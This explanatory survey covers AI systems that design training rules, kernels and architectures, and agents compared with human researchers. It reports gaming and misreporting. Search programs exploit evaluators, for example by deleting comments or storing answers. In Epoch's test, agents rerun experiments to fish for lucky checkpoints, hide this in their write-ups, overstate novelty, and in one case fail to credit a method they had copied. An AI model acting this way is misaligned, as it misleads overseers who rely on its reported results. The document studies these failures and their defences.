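The language model was o3-mini, which is far weaker than current models, so that part of the comparison may be out of date. But generalization is still a concern with newer systems. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* that algorithms designed by AI agents often did worse on new datasets than on those the agents used during development.

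### Training rules for language models

Developers of language models use reinforcement learning to improve skills such as mathematical reasoning, but none has disclosed using a learned rule like DiscoRL for this. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) presents PPO, GRPO and direct preference optimization as the standard methods, and all three are formulas that people wrote. GRPO, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has the model produce several answers to a question and rewards each by how it compares with the others.

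The form of the rule is a more likely obstacle to using DiscoRL on language models than access, since DeepMind has released Disco103's weights and code. DiscoRL needs a separate set of predictions for every possible action. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, but a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more. The evidence for DiscoRL also comes almost entirely from games, many of which give rewards throughout play, while a language model often gets a single reward at the end of its answer.

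That may leave a complicated rule less to improve. In *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026), a simplified version of GRPO beat the original on 17 of 27 tasks, although the researchers lacked the hardware to test larger models.

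## AlphaEvolve, a language model that evolves code

The search that produced Lion changed programs at random. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, also uses evolutionary search, but a language model writes the changes. Google has used some of the resulting code to train and run its own AI models.

### FunSearch, the predecessor

DeepMind first combined a language model with evolutionary search in FunSearch (2023), mainly to solve mathematical problems. FunSearch looked for programs that construct a mathematical object instead of looking for the object directly. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain the advantage using the search for a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no triangles or loops of four. An ordinary search adds and removes links one at a time, and it can get stuck on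 a messy network that no single change improves. The best objects often have a short description in code, so a search among short programs is more likely to find them. FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem, which concerns large sets of points with no three in a line, and better rules for packing items into bins.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two systems as follows:

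| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it can change | One Python function of 10 to 20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to score a candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on AI chips |
| Proposals needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Language models | Small ones; larger ones did not help | Better ones give better results |
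| Contents of the prompt | Earlier solutions | Also background material and test results |
| Goals | One score | Several scores at once |

### One round of the search

The user supplies a starting program, with comments that mark the parts open to change, and an evaluator that runs a program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats this cycle:

1. It draws a parent program from a database of earlier programs, plus a few other good ones as inspiration.
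2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores, instructions and any background the user has provided.
3. A language model proposes an edit, in the form of passages to find in the parent and passages to put in their place.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program. Quick, easy tests come first, and only promising programs go on to the slower ones.
5. The program goes into the database with its scores, where it can become a parent in turn.

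A search that always picked the top scorer could spend all its time refining one idea. The database therefore combines ideas from two older methods, MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each kind, and an island model, which lets several populations evolve separately. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), programs can be sorted into kinds by properties such as length or complexity.

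Novikov and colleagues illustrate the cycle with a small image classifier. The parent program reached 86.2% accuracy. The language model's proposed edit doubled the residual blocks (groups of layers with a skip connection) from three to six, replaced Adam with AdamW, and included a short explanation. So the same search can change an architecture and an optimizer in one edit. The example also shows how much human knowledge the language model brings. The search behind Lion had to start from copies of AdamW, whereas a language model has already been trained on text about it.

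### What each part contributes

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve's parts by removing them one at a time. They used two mathematical problems: multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications, and finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one. In the version without evolution, the language model received the original program every time, so it could not build on earlier successes. That version did worse than the full system on both problems, as did one without background information in the prompt.

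On the matrix problem, the team also got worse results when it used only a small language model, let the search change only the loss function, or stopped the language model from suggesting improvements to its own instructions. The team published these results as curves averaged over three runs, without a table of figures. The curves show that every part helped on these problems, but not how much each would help on others.

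A better language model isn't always worth its price. Georgiev and colleagues compared two models whose prices differed by a factor of 15 to 30. On an easy problem, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but beat the best published result for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate constructions. Some runs that mixed in cheap models beat runs that used only the strongest ones, perhaps because weaker models add variety.

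The recipe also works outside Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

### Faster kernels and fuller data centres

AlphaEvolve's best-known contribution to AI training concerns a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on an AI chip. This kernel multiplies matrices, which is much of the computation in a neural network. Large matrices don't fit into a chip's fast memory, so the kernel cuts them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the hardware and the shapes of the matrices. Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing it.

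AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule. The evaluator timed each candidate on real TPUs, using half of the matrix shapes collected from users. The team kept the other half for testing. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of the training time. Novikov and colleagues report that the search took days and replaced several months of engineering, although Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), puts the engineering time at weeks.

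In a separate experiment, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, from 1969, needed 49. Gemini's faster training comes instead from the improved kernel, which performs the same mathematical operation as before but divides it up differently.

AlphaEvolve also improved an attention kernel, the code that computes how a transformer relates each token to the others. It edited low-level code that a compiler had generated and that engineers rarely touch. This made the kernel 32% faster and the steps before and after it 15% faster. The evaluator compared the new code's outputs with the original's on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. The kernel was part of a model that Google was running on GPUs to serve users, so the edits sped up running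 the model rather than training it.

The third result is a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take new jobs, even if most of its processors are idle. For each machine that could run a job, the rule calculates

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

where c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use and m is the share of its free memory. The scheduler favours the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job would take half of the free capacity and half of the free memory on machine A, so that c = m = 0.5 and the score is −3. On machine B it would take 10% of the processors but 80% of the memory, which gives about −9. The rule prefers A, because B would be left with many idle processors and hardly any memory. The last two terms penalize this kind of imbalance, and the first two favour machines with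 plenty of room.

The team developed the rule in a simulator and tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used. After Google deployed it everywhere, the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

All three results save computation without changing what a model learns. Apart from rounding errors, a model trained with the faster kernel ends up with the same weights. Lion, VeLO and DiscoRL, by contrast, change how training updates the weights. Speedups also avoid the problem of scale transfer, because the evaluator can time a kernel on the real chip with full-size matrices.

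In its matrix multiplication search, AlphaEvolve redesigned a learning procedure, though only for one numerical problem. It started from a standard program that used Adam to look for new multiplication methods. After 15 successful edits, the program used AdamW, added random noise to the gradients and had a new loss term that pulled the numbers in its solutions towards integers and half-integers.

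### The case for readable code

For the scheduling problem, DeepMind could have used deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network to choose machines. Novikov and colleagues say they preferred AlphaEvolve's rule because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They give no figures for the neural network's performance. The rule is a single line of arithmetic, so an engineer can work out how it will treat a new type of machine before installing one. This matters because a mistake in the scheduling system could affect every Google data centre.

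They make a similar argument about chip design. AlphaEvolve proposed removing some unnecessary bits from a circuit in a future TPU, and it wrote the change in Verilog, the language hardware engineers normally use, so they could check it themselves. (Another design tool later found the same saving independently.)

Code isn't always readable, though. For most of their mathematical problems, Georgiev and colleagues evolved programs that search for an object within a time limit. The best object often came from a chain of such programs, each specialized for a different stage. People could not easily interpret these programs, but they could still study the object. Google Cloud's user guide *Context and prompt configuration* recommends adding a score for complexity if readability matters, and reports that AlphaEvolve can shorten files by up to half without hurting performance.

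### Learning algorithms for games with several players

*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, DeepMind, 2026) is the clearest published case of AlphaEvolve changing how a program learns. It applies AlphaEvolve to games with hidden information, such as poker.

Their starting point was counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR, a method people designed in 2007. The program plays against itself for many rounds. In every situation it calculates the regret r of each action, which is how much better that action would have done than the current strategy. It adds these up into a total R and then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals:

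probability of action a = max(R(a), 0) / Σ max(R(b), 0)

If the totals for raising, calling and folding are 3, 1 and −2, the program raises 75% of the time, calls 25% of the time and never folds. Its final strategy is an average of its strategies from all rounds. The measure of success is exploitability, the average amount a player could gain by switching to the best possible reply. Exploitability is zero at an equilibrium.

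AlphaEvolve could rewrite the code that builds up the totals, turns them into probabilities and forms the program's average. The evaluator measured exploitability after 1,000 rounds on four small games. The search produced VAD-CFR, which had lower exploitability than all the human-designed versions on 15 of 18 games. The search had not used 14 of those 18 games.

An expert can read VAD-CFR line by line, but it has more than a dozen constants and some odd features. One line reduces the weight of rounds with large regrets in the average, while another increases it. Li and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to find out which mattered. The table shows their logarithmic scores as ratios.

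| Part removed | Exploitability on the 4 training games | Exploitability on the 14 test games |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment for volatile regrets | 7 times higher | 1.07 times higher |
| 10% boost to positive regrets | 9 times higher | 1.6 times higher |
| Prediction of the next regrets | 11 million times higher | 8 times higher |
| Fast forgetting of negative totals | 16,000 times higher | 12 times higher |
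| Leaving the first 500 rounds out of the average | 180,000 times higher | 100 times higher |

The adjustment for volatility, which gave the algorithm its name, helped on the training games but hardly at all on the others. The team then wrote a simpler version, WOP-CFR, that keeps only the last three parts. WOP-CFR's exploitability was typically about six times higher than VAD-CFR's on the training games but 24% lower on the test games. So some of the complexity only improved the score on the four games the evaluator used.

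The forgetting rule shows how far people can explain the result. In round t, WOP-CFR updates each total as follows:

R ← d · R + r

d = t^1.5 / (t^1.5 + 1) if R ≥ 0, and d = t^−0.1 / (t^−0.1 + 1) if R < 0

In round 100, d is 0.999 for a positive total and 0.39 for a negative one. A positive total therefore lasts, while less than 1% of a negative one remains after five rounds, so the action soon gets another chance. Li and colleagues give much the same explanation, but also write that d itself falls rapidly towards zero. The formula contradicts this, since d for negative totals falls only from 0.5 in round 1 to 0.33 in round 1,000. Negative totals shrink quickly because the program applies d again in every round.

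Leaving out the early rounds also makes sense, because early strategies are poor. But 500 is exactly half the length of the evaluator's runs, so the number may suit the test more than the games. A run of fewer than 500 rounds would produce no average.

People can therefore explain the main parts of this algorithm, but not why this combination works so well. Li and colleagues have no proof that it converges to an equilibrium. They ran the search only once, so another run might produce an algorithm with different parts. Their tests also used exact calculations on fairly small games, without neural networks.

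A second search, for a method that trains new strategies against a growing population of old ones, had a similar result. Two of the evolved features made results on the test games slightly worse, and the team again wrote a simpler version that did better on those games. Li and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is most useful for proposing mechanisms, which researchers then test and simplify, as Chen and colleagues did with Lion.

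### Deployments up to late 2026

Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve for Google Cloud customers in December 2025, and Google opened it to all Cloud customers in July 2026. It had become a regular tool for designing TPUs at Google by May 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). It also took two days instead of months to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, and it reduced by 20% the extra data that the Spanner database writes. Like the earlier results at Google, these make computing more efficient but don't change how models learn.

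Some customers have used AlphaEvolve to change their models. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports that Klarna, a payments company, tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. Klarna doubled the training speed of a large model and improved the model's quality, with changes to the architecture that its engineers say nobody would have tried. WPP, an advertising company, improved the accuracy of its predictions by 5 to 10%, after manual work had gained about 1%.

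These are customers' statements in a product announcement, and they don't include enough detail to tell how well tuned the earlier models were. None is about the learning rule or architecture of a leading language model. Google has confirmed that AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training, but it has not reported using an AlphaEvolve design to change how Gemini learns.

### The need for a good evaluator

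Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automated evaluator. This helps explain why its successes in AI training are mostly speedups. An evaluator can time a new kernel in seconds and compare its output with the old kernel's, but to score a new learning rule, it has to train a model. AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing time per candidate, which is far too little to train a leading language model. A search for better learning rules would therefore have to use small proxy tasks, with the same transfer problems as earlier searches.

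The evaluator also has to measure what people want. In an example from Google Cloud's guide, a user who wants simpler code rewards programs for having fewer characters. The language model deletes all the comments, which improves the score but makes the code harder to read and no simpler. The guide recommends measuring the code's structure instead, for example by counting its possible paths or the elements in its syntax tree.

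Other exploits are harder to spot. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns that a program may take advantage of rounding errors or of test data that has leaked into the search. It recommends hiding the scoring code from the language model, testing the highest-scoring programs on new data and distrusting any program that finishes within microseconds, since it has probably stored the answer. InfoQ (2026) points to fast code with subtle errors that the tests miss.

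Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* recommends failing any incorrect program outright, however fast, as the main defence against such exploits. Google Cloud also suggests partial credit in *Evaluator implementation patterns*, because a program that passes four tests out of five is closer to a solution than one that passes none. Partial credit gives the search something to improve on, but it also lets a wrong program score well if the penalty is too small.

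Writing a good evaluator can take a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, describes months of effort to find the constraints and scores that led to valid solutions. Mathematical problems, which already had an exact definition of success, usually took Georgiev and colleagues no more than a few hours to set up.

Formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof that a program is correct, is much harder to game than a set of tests. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) combines it with teams of AI agents to improve quantum algorithms. A proof can show that a faster algorithm gives the right answer, but nobody has a comparable way to prove that a new training rule will produce a better language model.

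## Language model agents that design architectures

AlphaEvolve is a general-purpose tool, but since mid-2025 other groups have built agents specifically to invent architectures. These agents draw on research papers, propose a design, write the code, train a small model and use the result to plan the next attempt. Much of this work looks for a replacement for attention that needs less compute. Attention is the part of a transformer that lets each token use information from the tokens before it.

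### Attention and linear attention

For each token, an attention layer calculates a query, a key and a value, which are three lists of numbers. Stacked into matrices Q, K and V, they go into the formula

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of the list that makes up a key. The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key. The softmax function turns each token's comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about a million comparisons and one of 100,000 tokens needs about 10 billion, so long texts are expensive.

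Linear attention replaces these comparisons with a memory of fixed size, a matrix S. In the simplest version, the layer adds v·kᵀ to the memory for each new token and outputs S·q. The computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but a fixed memory can't hold every detail of a long one. DeltaNet, a human design, makes better use of the space by correcting the memory:

S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

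Here Sk is what the memory currently returns for the key k, and β sets the strength of the correction. If the memory returns 3 for some key, the new value is 5, and kᵀk = 1, then plain addition changes the returned value to 8, while DeltaNet with β = 1 changes it to 5. Mamba2, another human design, lets old contents fade at a rate that depends on the input.

### How the agents write and test designs

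Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced a system called ASI-ARCH in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. It starts from DeltaNet and repeats this cycle:

1. A "researcher" agent receives one of the ten best designs so far, four others from the top 50, and notes from a library that summarizes about 100 papers. It writes a new design as code, with a reason for the change.
2. Automatic checks reject faulty code and near-copies of earlier ideas.
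3. An "engineer" agent trains a model of 20 million weights on a billion tokens and fixes any errors that come up.
4. An "analyst" agent compares the result with those of related designs and records the lessons.

The score of a design is

fitness = ⅓ · [σ(improvement in loss) + σ(improvement on benchmarks) + rating]

The function σ flattens out for large values, so no single measurement can dominate the score. A third of the score is a language model's subjective rating of qualities such as novelty and elegance.

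Agents that can write any code can accidentally invalidate the test. During training, a language model processes a whole passage at once, and a faulty layer may give it access to the word it is supposed to predict. *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations* (Woehrle, Ericsson and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple check that runs the model on the full passage, then again with everything after a certain position blanked out. The prediction at that position must stay the same. ASI-ARCH runs a similar check on its larger models. It also discards any small model whose loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that the result must be invalid, so it would also reject a real improvement of that size.

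*Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) describes Genesys, a system that takes more care over the code. Genesys begins with five human-designed architectures and divides each into units, such as an attention unit and a feed-forward unit. One agent proposes a design, usually by rewriting one unit, sometimes by combining units from two designs, and occasionally by starting from scratch. A second agent reviews the proposal, and then a third writes the code one unit at a time, keeping every unit that passes the tests.

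Writing a design one unit at a time saves a lot of work. Suppose a design has eight units and each attempt at a unit independently has a 70% chance of being valid. A complete design written in one go is then valid only 0.7⁸ ≈ 6% of the time, so an agent would need about 17 attempts, or 139 units of code. Writing the units one at a time and retrying each until it is valid takes about 8 / 0.7 ≈ 11 units. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, the full system produced valid code for 92% of proposals, about 86 percentage points more than direct prompting.

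### Results at up to 1.3 billion weights

ASI-ARCH ran 1,773 experiments, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet at 20 million weights. The team retrained about 150 of them at 340 million weights and counted 105 as state of the art. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same numbers of rounds and designs but describes the 105 more modestly, as surpassing DeltaNet.

The first version of the ASI-ARCH paper, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, presented the steady growth in the number of discoveries as a scaling law for scientific discovery. But the number of designs that beat a fixed baseline rises in a straight line whenever the success rate stays constant. A more useful law would predict how much the best design improves with more computation. Xu and colleagues report that the leading designs kept improving throughout the run, but those models had only 20 million weights.

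Five designs were then tested at 1.3 billion weights after training on 15 billion tokens. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of three of these designs and three human designs.

| Model | 8 benchmarks used in the search | 6 new benchmarks | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet (ASI-ARCH) | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
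| HierGateNet (ASI-ARCH) | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet (ASI-ARCH) | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 |

The best design gained 0.97 points over DeltaNet, nearly three times Mamba2's gain of 0.34. Both gains are small, and the averages have no margins of error. Gated DeltaNet, a human refinement of DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below it, and one benchmark of yes/no questions accounts for 0.47 of that. So one benchmark can move the average by about half of ASI-ARCH's best gain. On the six new benchmarks, the best design's lead over DeltaNet was only 0.25 points.

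The new designs also trained 18 to 32% slower than DeltaNet and needed 42 to 99% more memory. In the same time, DeltaNet could have trained on 21 to 48% more text, which might have erased the difference in performance.

Genesys produced 1,162 designs and trained models with 1,062 of them. It tested designs at several model sizes, with about 1,000 trials at 14 million weights and only five at 350 million. Cheng and colleagues report that the best designs matched or beat the human designs on seven of nine benchmarks at 125 million weights and on six of nine at 350 million.

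Those counts overstate the result, since Genesys's designs performed about as well as the human ones overall. At 350 million weights, the six wins are spread across all five discovered designs, so no single design beat the human ones on six benchmarks. The best of the five, Geogate, averaged 61.81%, compared with 61.78% for the ordinary GPT-style transformer. As a group, the discovered designs averaged 60.2% and the human ones 60.8%. Random guessing would score about 49.5%, so these small models left little room for one architecture to stand out.

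### Arrangements of known blocks

In May 2026, Pepe, Lin and colleagues at Meta published *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, which describes two systems. AIRA-Compose arranges known types of layer, and AIRA-Design writes new attention mechanisms and training scripts.

AIRA-Compose gave 11 agents 24 hours to explore arrangements in models with millions of weights. The team then extended the best ones to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights. This produced 14 architectures, some based on the transformer and others on a mixture of transformer and Mamba layers. Such designs are very readable. With A for attention, M for Mamba and F for a feed-forward layer, a hybrid might look like this invented example:

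M → F → M → F → A → F → M → F

An expert who knows the three kinds of layer can quickly see how the whole design fits together, but would find it much harder to say why this order should work better than another, or whether it still would in a model with ten times as many layers.

At 1 billion weights, the transformer-based AIRAformer-D improved accuracy by 2.4% over Llama 3.2, Meta's own human-designed transformer from 2024, and the hybrid AIRAhybrid-D improved it by 3.8%. The team retrained the Llama 3.2 architecture under the same budget, which makes the comparison fairer because the released model had also learned from larger Llama models. But Meta made the small Llama 3.2 models by pruning a bigger one, so their proportions may not be ideal for training from scratch. A transformer with the same kinds of layer and carefully tuned proportions would be a stronger baseline.

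People invented Mamba layers and were already mixing them with attention, so some of the hybrid's larger gain of 3.8% may come simply from its being a hybrid. A comparison with another hybrid is more informative. Pepe and colleagues report that AIRAhybrid-C scales 23% faster than Nemotron-2, a human-designed hybrid from Nvidia, meaning that it improves faster as training computation grows. They also report that AIRAformer-C scales 54% faster than Llama 3.2 and 71% faster than the best transformer from Composer, an earlier automated search, which implies that Composer's transformer scaled about 10% more slowly than Llama 3.2. The agents therefore seem to have done better than the older search, but their advantage over people rests on curves fitted to small models.

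AIRA-Design gave its 20 agents more freedom, and the attention mechanisms they produced fell slightly short of the best human designs. On the Long Range Arena, a set of tasks with long inputs, they came within 2.3% of the best human design on document matching and within 2.6% on text classification.

### A comparison with equal computation

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, October 2026) addressed several of these weaknesses. The researchers gave each of 16 GPT-6 Astra agents a profile of a different field, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems. The agents started from Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), a human design from the same year. They could change only the memory mechanism, and a design could take at most 1.2 times as long per training step as GDN2. Every model received the same total computation, so designs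 that needed more computation per token trained on less text.

In 80 rounds the agents tested 63 designs at 150 million weights. The best was Context-First DeltaNet, or CFDN. It adds a list of numbers, c, that contributes the same information to every query, while the matrix S still gives an answer specific to each query. Leaving out the gates and other refinements, the update is roughly

c ← c + η(v − c − Sk)

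S ← S + β(v − c − Sk)kᵀ

where η sets how strongly c changes and the second line uses the new c. Suppose c is 0, the matrix returns 2 and the correct value is 6, which leaves an error of 4. With η = 0.25, c rises to 1. The matrix then corrects the remaining error of 3, so with β = 1 and kᵀk = 1 the two add up to 6.

The agents developed the design in stages. The linear attention specialist proposed the extra list, building on a human precedent, and the adaptive filtering specialist improved the scaling of the corrections. A later version updated the matrix first, which helped language modelling but hurt reasoning and retrieval. An agent specialising in predictive representations noticed this and reversed the order.

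The team then trained CFDN and three human designs at 1.3 billion weights. Perplexity is better when lower, and the other scores are percentages.

| Model | Training tokens (billions) | Perplexity on WikiText | Common-sense questions | Artificial retrieval tasks | Real-world retrieval tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 100.0 | 16.27 | 53.73 | 54.99 | 33.17 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 99.2 | 16.05 | 53.90 | 59.11 | 32.47 |
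| GDN2 | 87.2 | 16.05 | 52.65 | 66.86 | 32.52 |
| CFDN | 87.2 | 15.74 | 54.53 | 67.29 | 33.41 |

CFDN came first in every column. All models used the optimizer settings from the GDN2 paper, which probably didn't put GDN2 at a disadvantage. This is better evidence that an agent beat recent human work than ASI-ARCH or Genesys provided.

However, the size of the gains did not carry over reliably to full tests or larger models. In the quick tests that guided the search, CFDN scored 50.00% on retrieval, compared with 28.91% for GDN2. In the full tests, its lead was about 4 points at the same model size and 0.43 points at 1.3 billion weights. On common-sense questions, CFDN was slightly worse than GDN2 at the small size and almost 2 points better at the large one. The comparison included no ordinary transformer or hybrid.

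The choice of evaluator mattered too. When Liu and colleagues ran a separate search that scored only language modelling, the winning design had much lower perplexity than CFDN on one text benchmark (46.40 against 52.33) but did worse on all their other tests.

### Human ideas in the agents' designs

Language model agents can write any program, so a narrow search space doesn't limit them as it did the early architecture searches. But they stay close to what people have published. Xu and colleagues had a language model trace the components of ASI-ARCH's designs to their sources. It attributed 51.7% to the library of human papers, 38.2% to lessons from the system's own experiments and 10.1% to original ideas. Among the 105 best designs, the share from original ideas was 6.6%. These designs mostly combined gates and convolutions, which people already used widely.

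These percentages are one language model's judgement of what counts as original, but Genesys provides a more direct measurement. Over the first 300 designs, average performance rose by 4.10 percentage points with the full system, by 3.37 without access to the literature and by 2.20 without experimental results, so the experiments contributed more than the literature. Removing the literature did not remove human knowledge, though, because the language models had already learned from human text.

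Two newer systems depend less on existing designs. Woehrle and colleagues used ordinary evolutionary search, without a language model, to build language architectures from basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. The search found capable models from scratch, though none had more than 20 million weights. In *EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026), agents designed image networks without a starting architecture or a fixed search space. The resulting network had an error rate of 2.05% on CIFAR-10, lower than that of the earlier search methods in the paper's comparison.

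The designs are readable because they stay close to known parts. FusionGatedFIRNet, for example, sends information along several parallel paths, some for nearby words and some for distant ones, and controls each path with a separate gate. It is less clear whether anyone understands why it works. ASI-ARCH's analyst agent writes an explanation for every result, but it infers each component's effect by comparing related designs, not by removing components one at a time in controlled tests.

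To test whether the lessons generalize, Xu and colleagues had the system turn them into design rules and apply these to three other human-designed architectures at 340 million weights. Average accuracy rose by 2.05 points for GLA, the architecture most similar to DeltaNet, but by only 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2. The rules seem to apply more to architectures similar to DeltaNet than to sequence models in general.

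### Machine-found architectures in released models

Liquid AI, an American company that makes small, efficient models, is the clearest case of adoption. Its search method, *STAR* (2024), evolves architectures without using language model agents. STAR encodes each architecture as a list of numbers that describe the types of operation and how they connect. It then recombines and mutates these lists to find architectures with high quality and few weights.

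A year later, Liquid AI published the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of released models with 350 million to 8.3 billion weights. The company chose the architecture with an automated search that tested candidates on real hardware, because the models have to run within the speed and memory limits of devices such as phones. The search space included elaborate combinations of convolution, linear attention and other mechanisms, but the chosen design was simpler, with short gated convolutions in most layers and ordinary attention in a few. Adding linear attention brought no further benefit within those limits.

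So a machine-found architecture has been adopted, at least for small models. People designed all of its blocks, and the search chose which to use and how many. The result is as readable as AIRA-Compose's arrangements, and the reason for choosing it is fairly clear, since short convolutions take little time and memory on a small device.

Public information isn't enough to determine whether an AI system came up with any part of the architecture of the most capable models of 2026. Developers of closed models often keep their designs secret. A company that releases a model's weights has to reveal the architecture, because nobody could run the model without it, but it doesn't have to say whether a person, a search program or an agent designed it.

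## AI agents against human researchers at inventing training methods

The best agent-designed architectures now do slightly better than recent human ones, at least in models of around a billion weights. In 2026 several groups compared agents with human researchers on a similar problem, inventing training methods. The agents clearly lost one of these comparisons and clearly won another. Most of the work concerns post-training, the stage in which developers take a language model that has already learned to predict text and teach it to reason, follow instructions and avoid harmful behaviour.

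### Rediscovering a human method

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tested whether AI agents could find a training method as good as one that people had recently published, without having seen the published one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results of this test, called InnovationEval.

The human method was SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), from January 2026. It deals with a weakness of standard reinforcement learning for language models. Under GRPO, each answer gets a single score. If a program of 300 tokens fails because of one wrong symbol, training discourages all 300 tokens equally. But a failed program often produces an error message that says much more than the score does. SDPO uses this information as follows:

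1. The model reads a problem x and writes an answer y.
2. The program that checks the answer returns feedback f, such as an error message.
3. The same model reads the problem again together with the feedback, and recalculates the probabilities for each token of its original answer. In this role it is the teacher.
4. Training moves the model's probabilities without the feedback towards the teacher's.

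The loss is

L = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

where π gives the probabilities for the next token and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The second set stays fixed during the update. Suppose the model gave "<" a probability of 60% at some point in a loop, but gives it only 10% after reading the error message. Training then pushes that token down hard, while tokens the teacher still agrees with barely change.

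Epoch gave two agents the task of developing a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing baseline. One ran on Anthropic's Fable 5 and the other on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared their results with SDPO's, which amounts to calculating

share of the gain = (agent's score − baseline) / (SDPO's score − baseline)

On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and part of the improvement came from outside the scope of the task. The figure falls to 15% when only the improvement within scope is counted and scores are compared after similar training times. If the baseline had scored 50 and SDPO 60, for example, Sol would have scored 53.5 on the first measure and 51.5 on the second. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access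 to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents also inflated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. If a method has no effect and its scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average look about 1.5 points better than the baseline. The transcripts show that both models recognized this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model. Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also overstated how new the methods were. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had a related problem with Sol in June, when its estimate of the model's abilities depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.

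While Epoch was finishing the work, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model, using a method based on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Its description of the method did not mention SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these models matched the original score, so the agents had difficulty both finding a good idea and making one work.

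InnovationEval has so far used only one human method and had no human control group. Epoch chose SDPO knowing that it had succeeded, whereas most ideas that researchers try do not. A human team with 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet might also have missed it. The agents therefore fell well short of a published success, which is a higher standard than the average researcher's work. Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

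### Fixing faults in small models

The agents did much better in an August study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. An alignment failure is behaviour that developers don't want, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). The study covered ten such failures, each in a model of roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating this cycle:

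1. An agent reads a survey of the literature and the other agents' results, searches the web and chooses a method.
2. It writes a short paper that describes the method, before any results exist.
3. Two monitoring programs, also based on language models, check the code. They reject it if it uses benchmark data, imitates a stronger model or does something the paper leaves out.
4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scores the result.

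For each benchmark, the score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour the method closes:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

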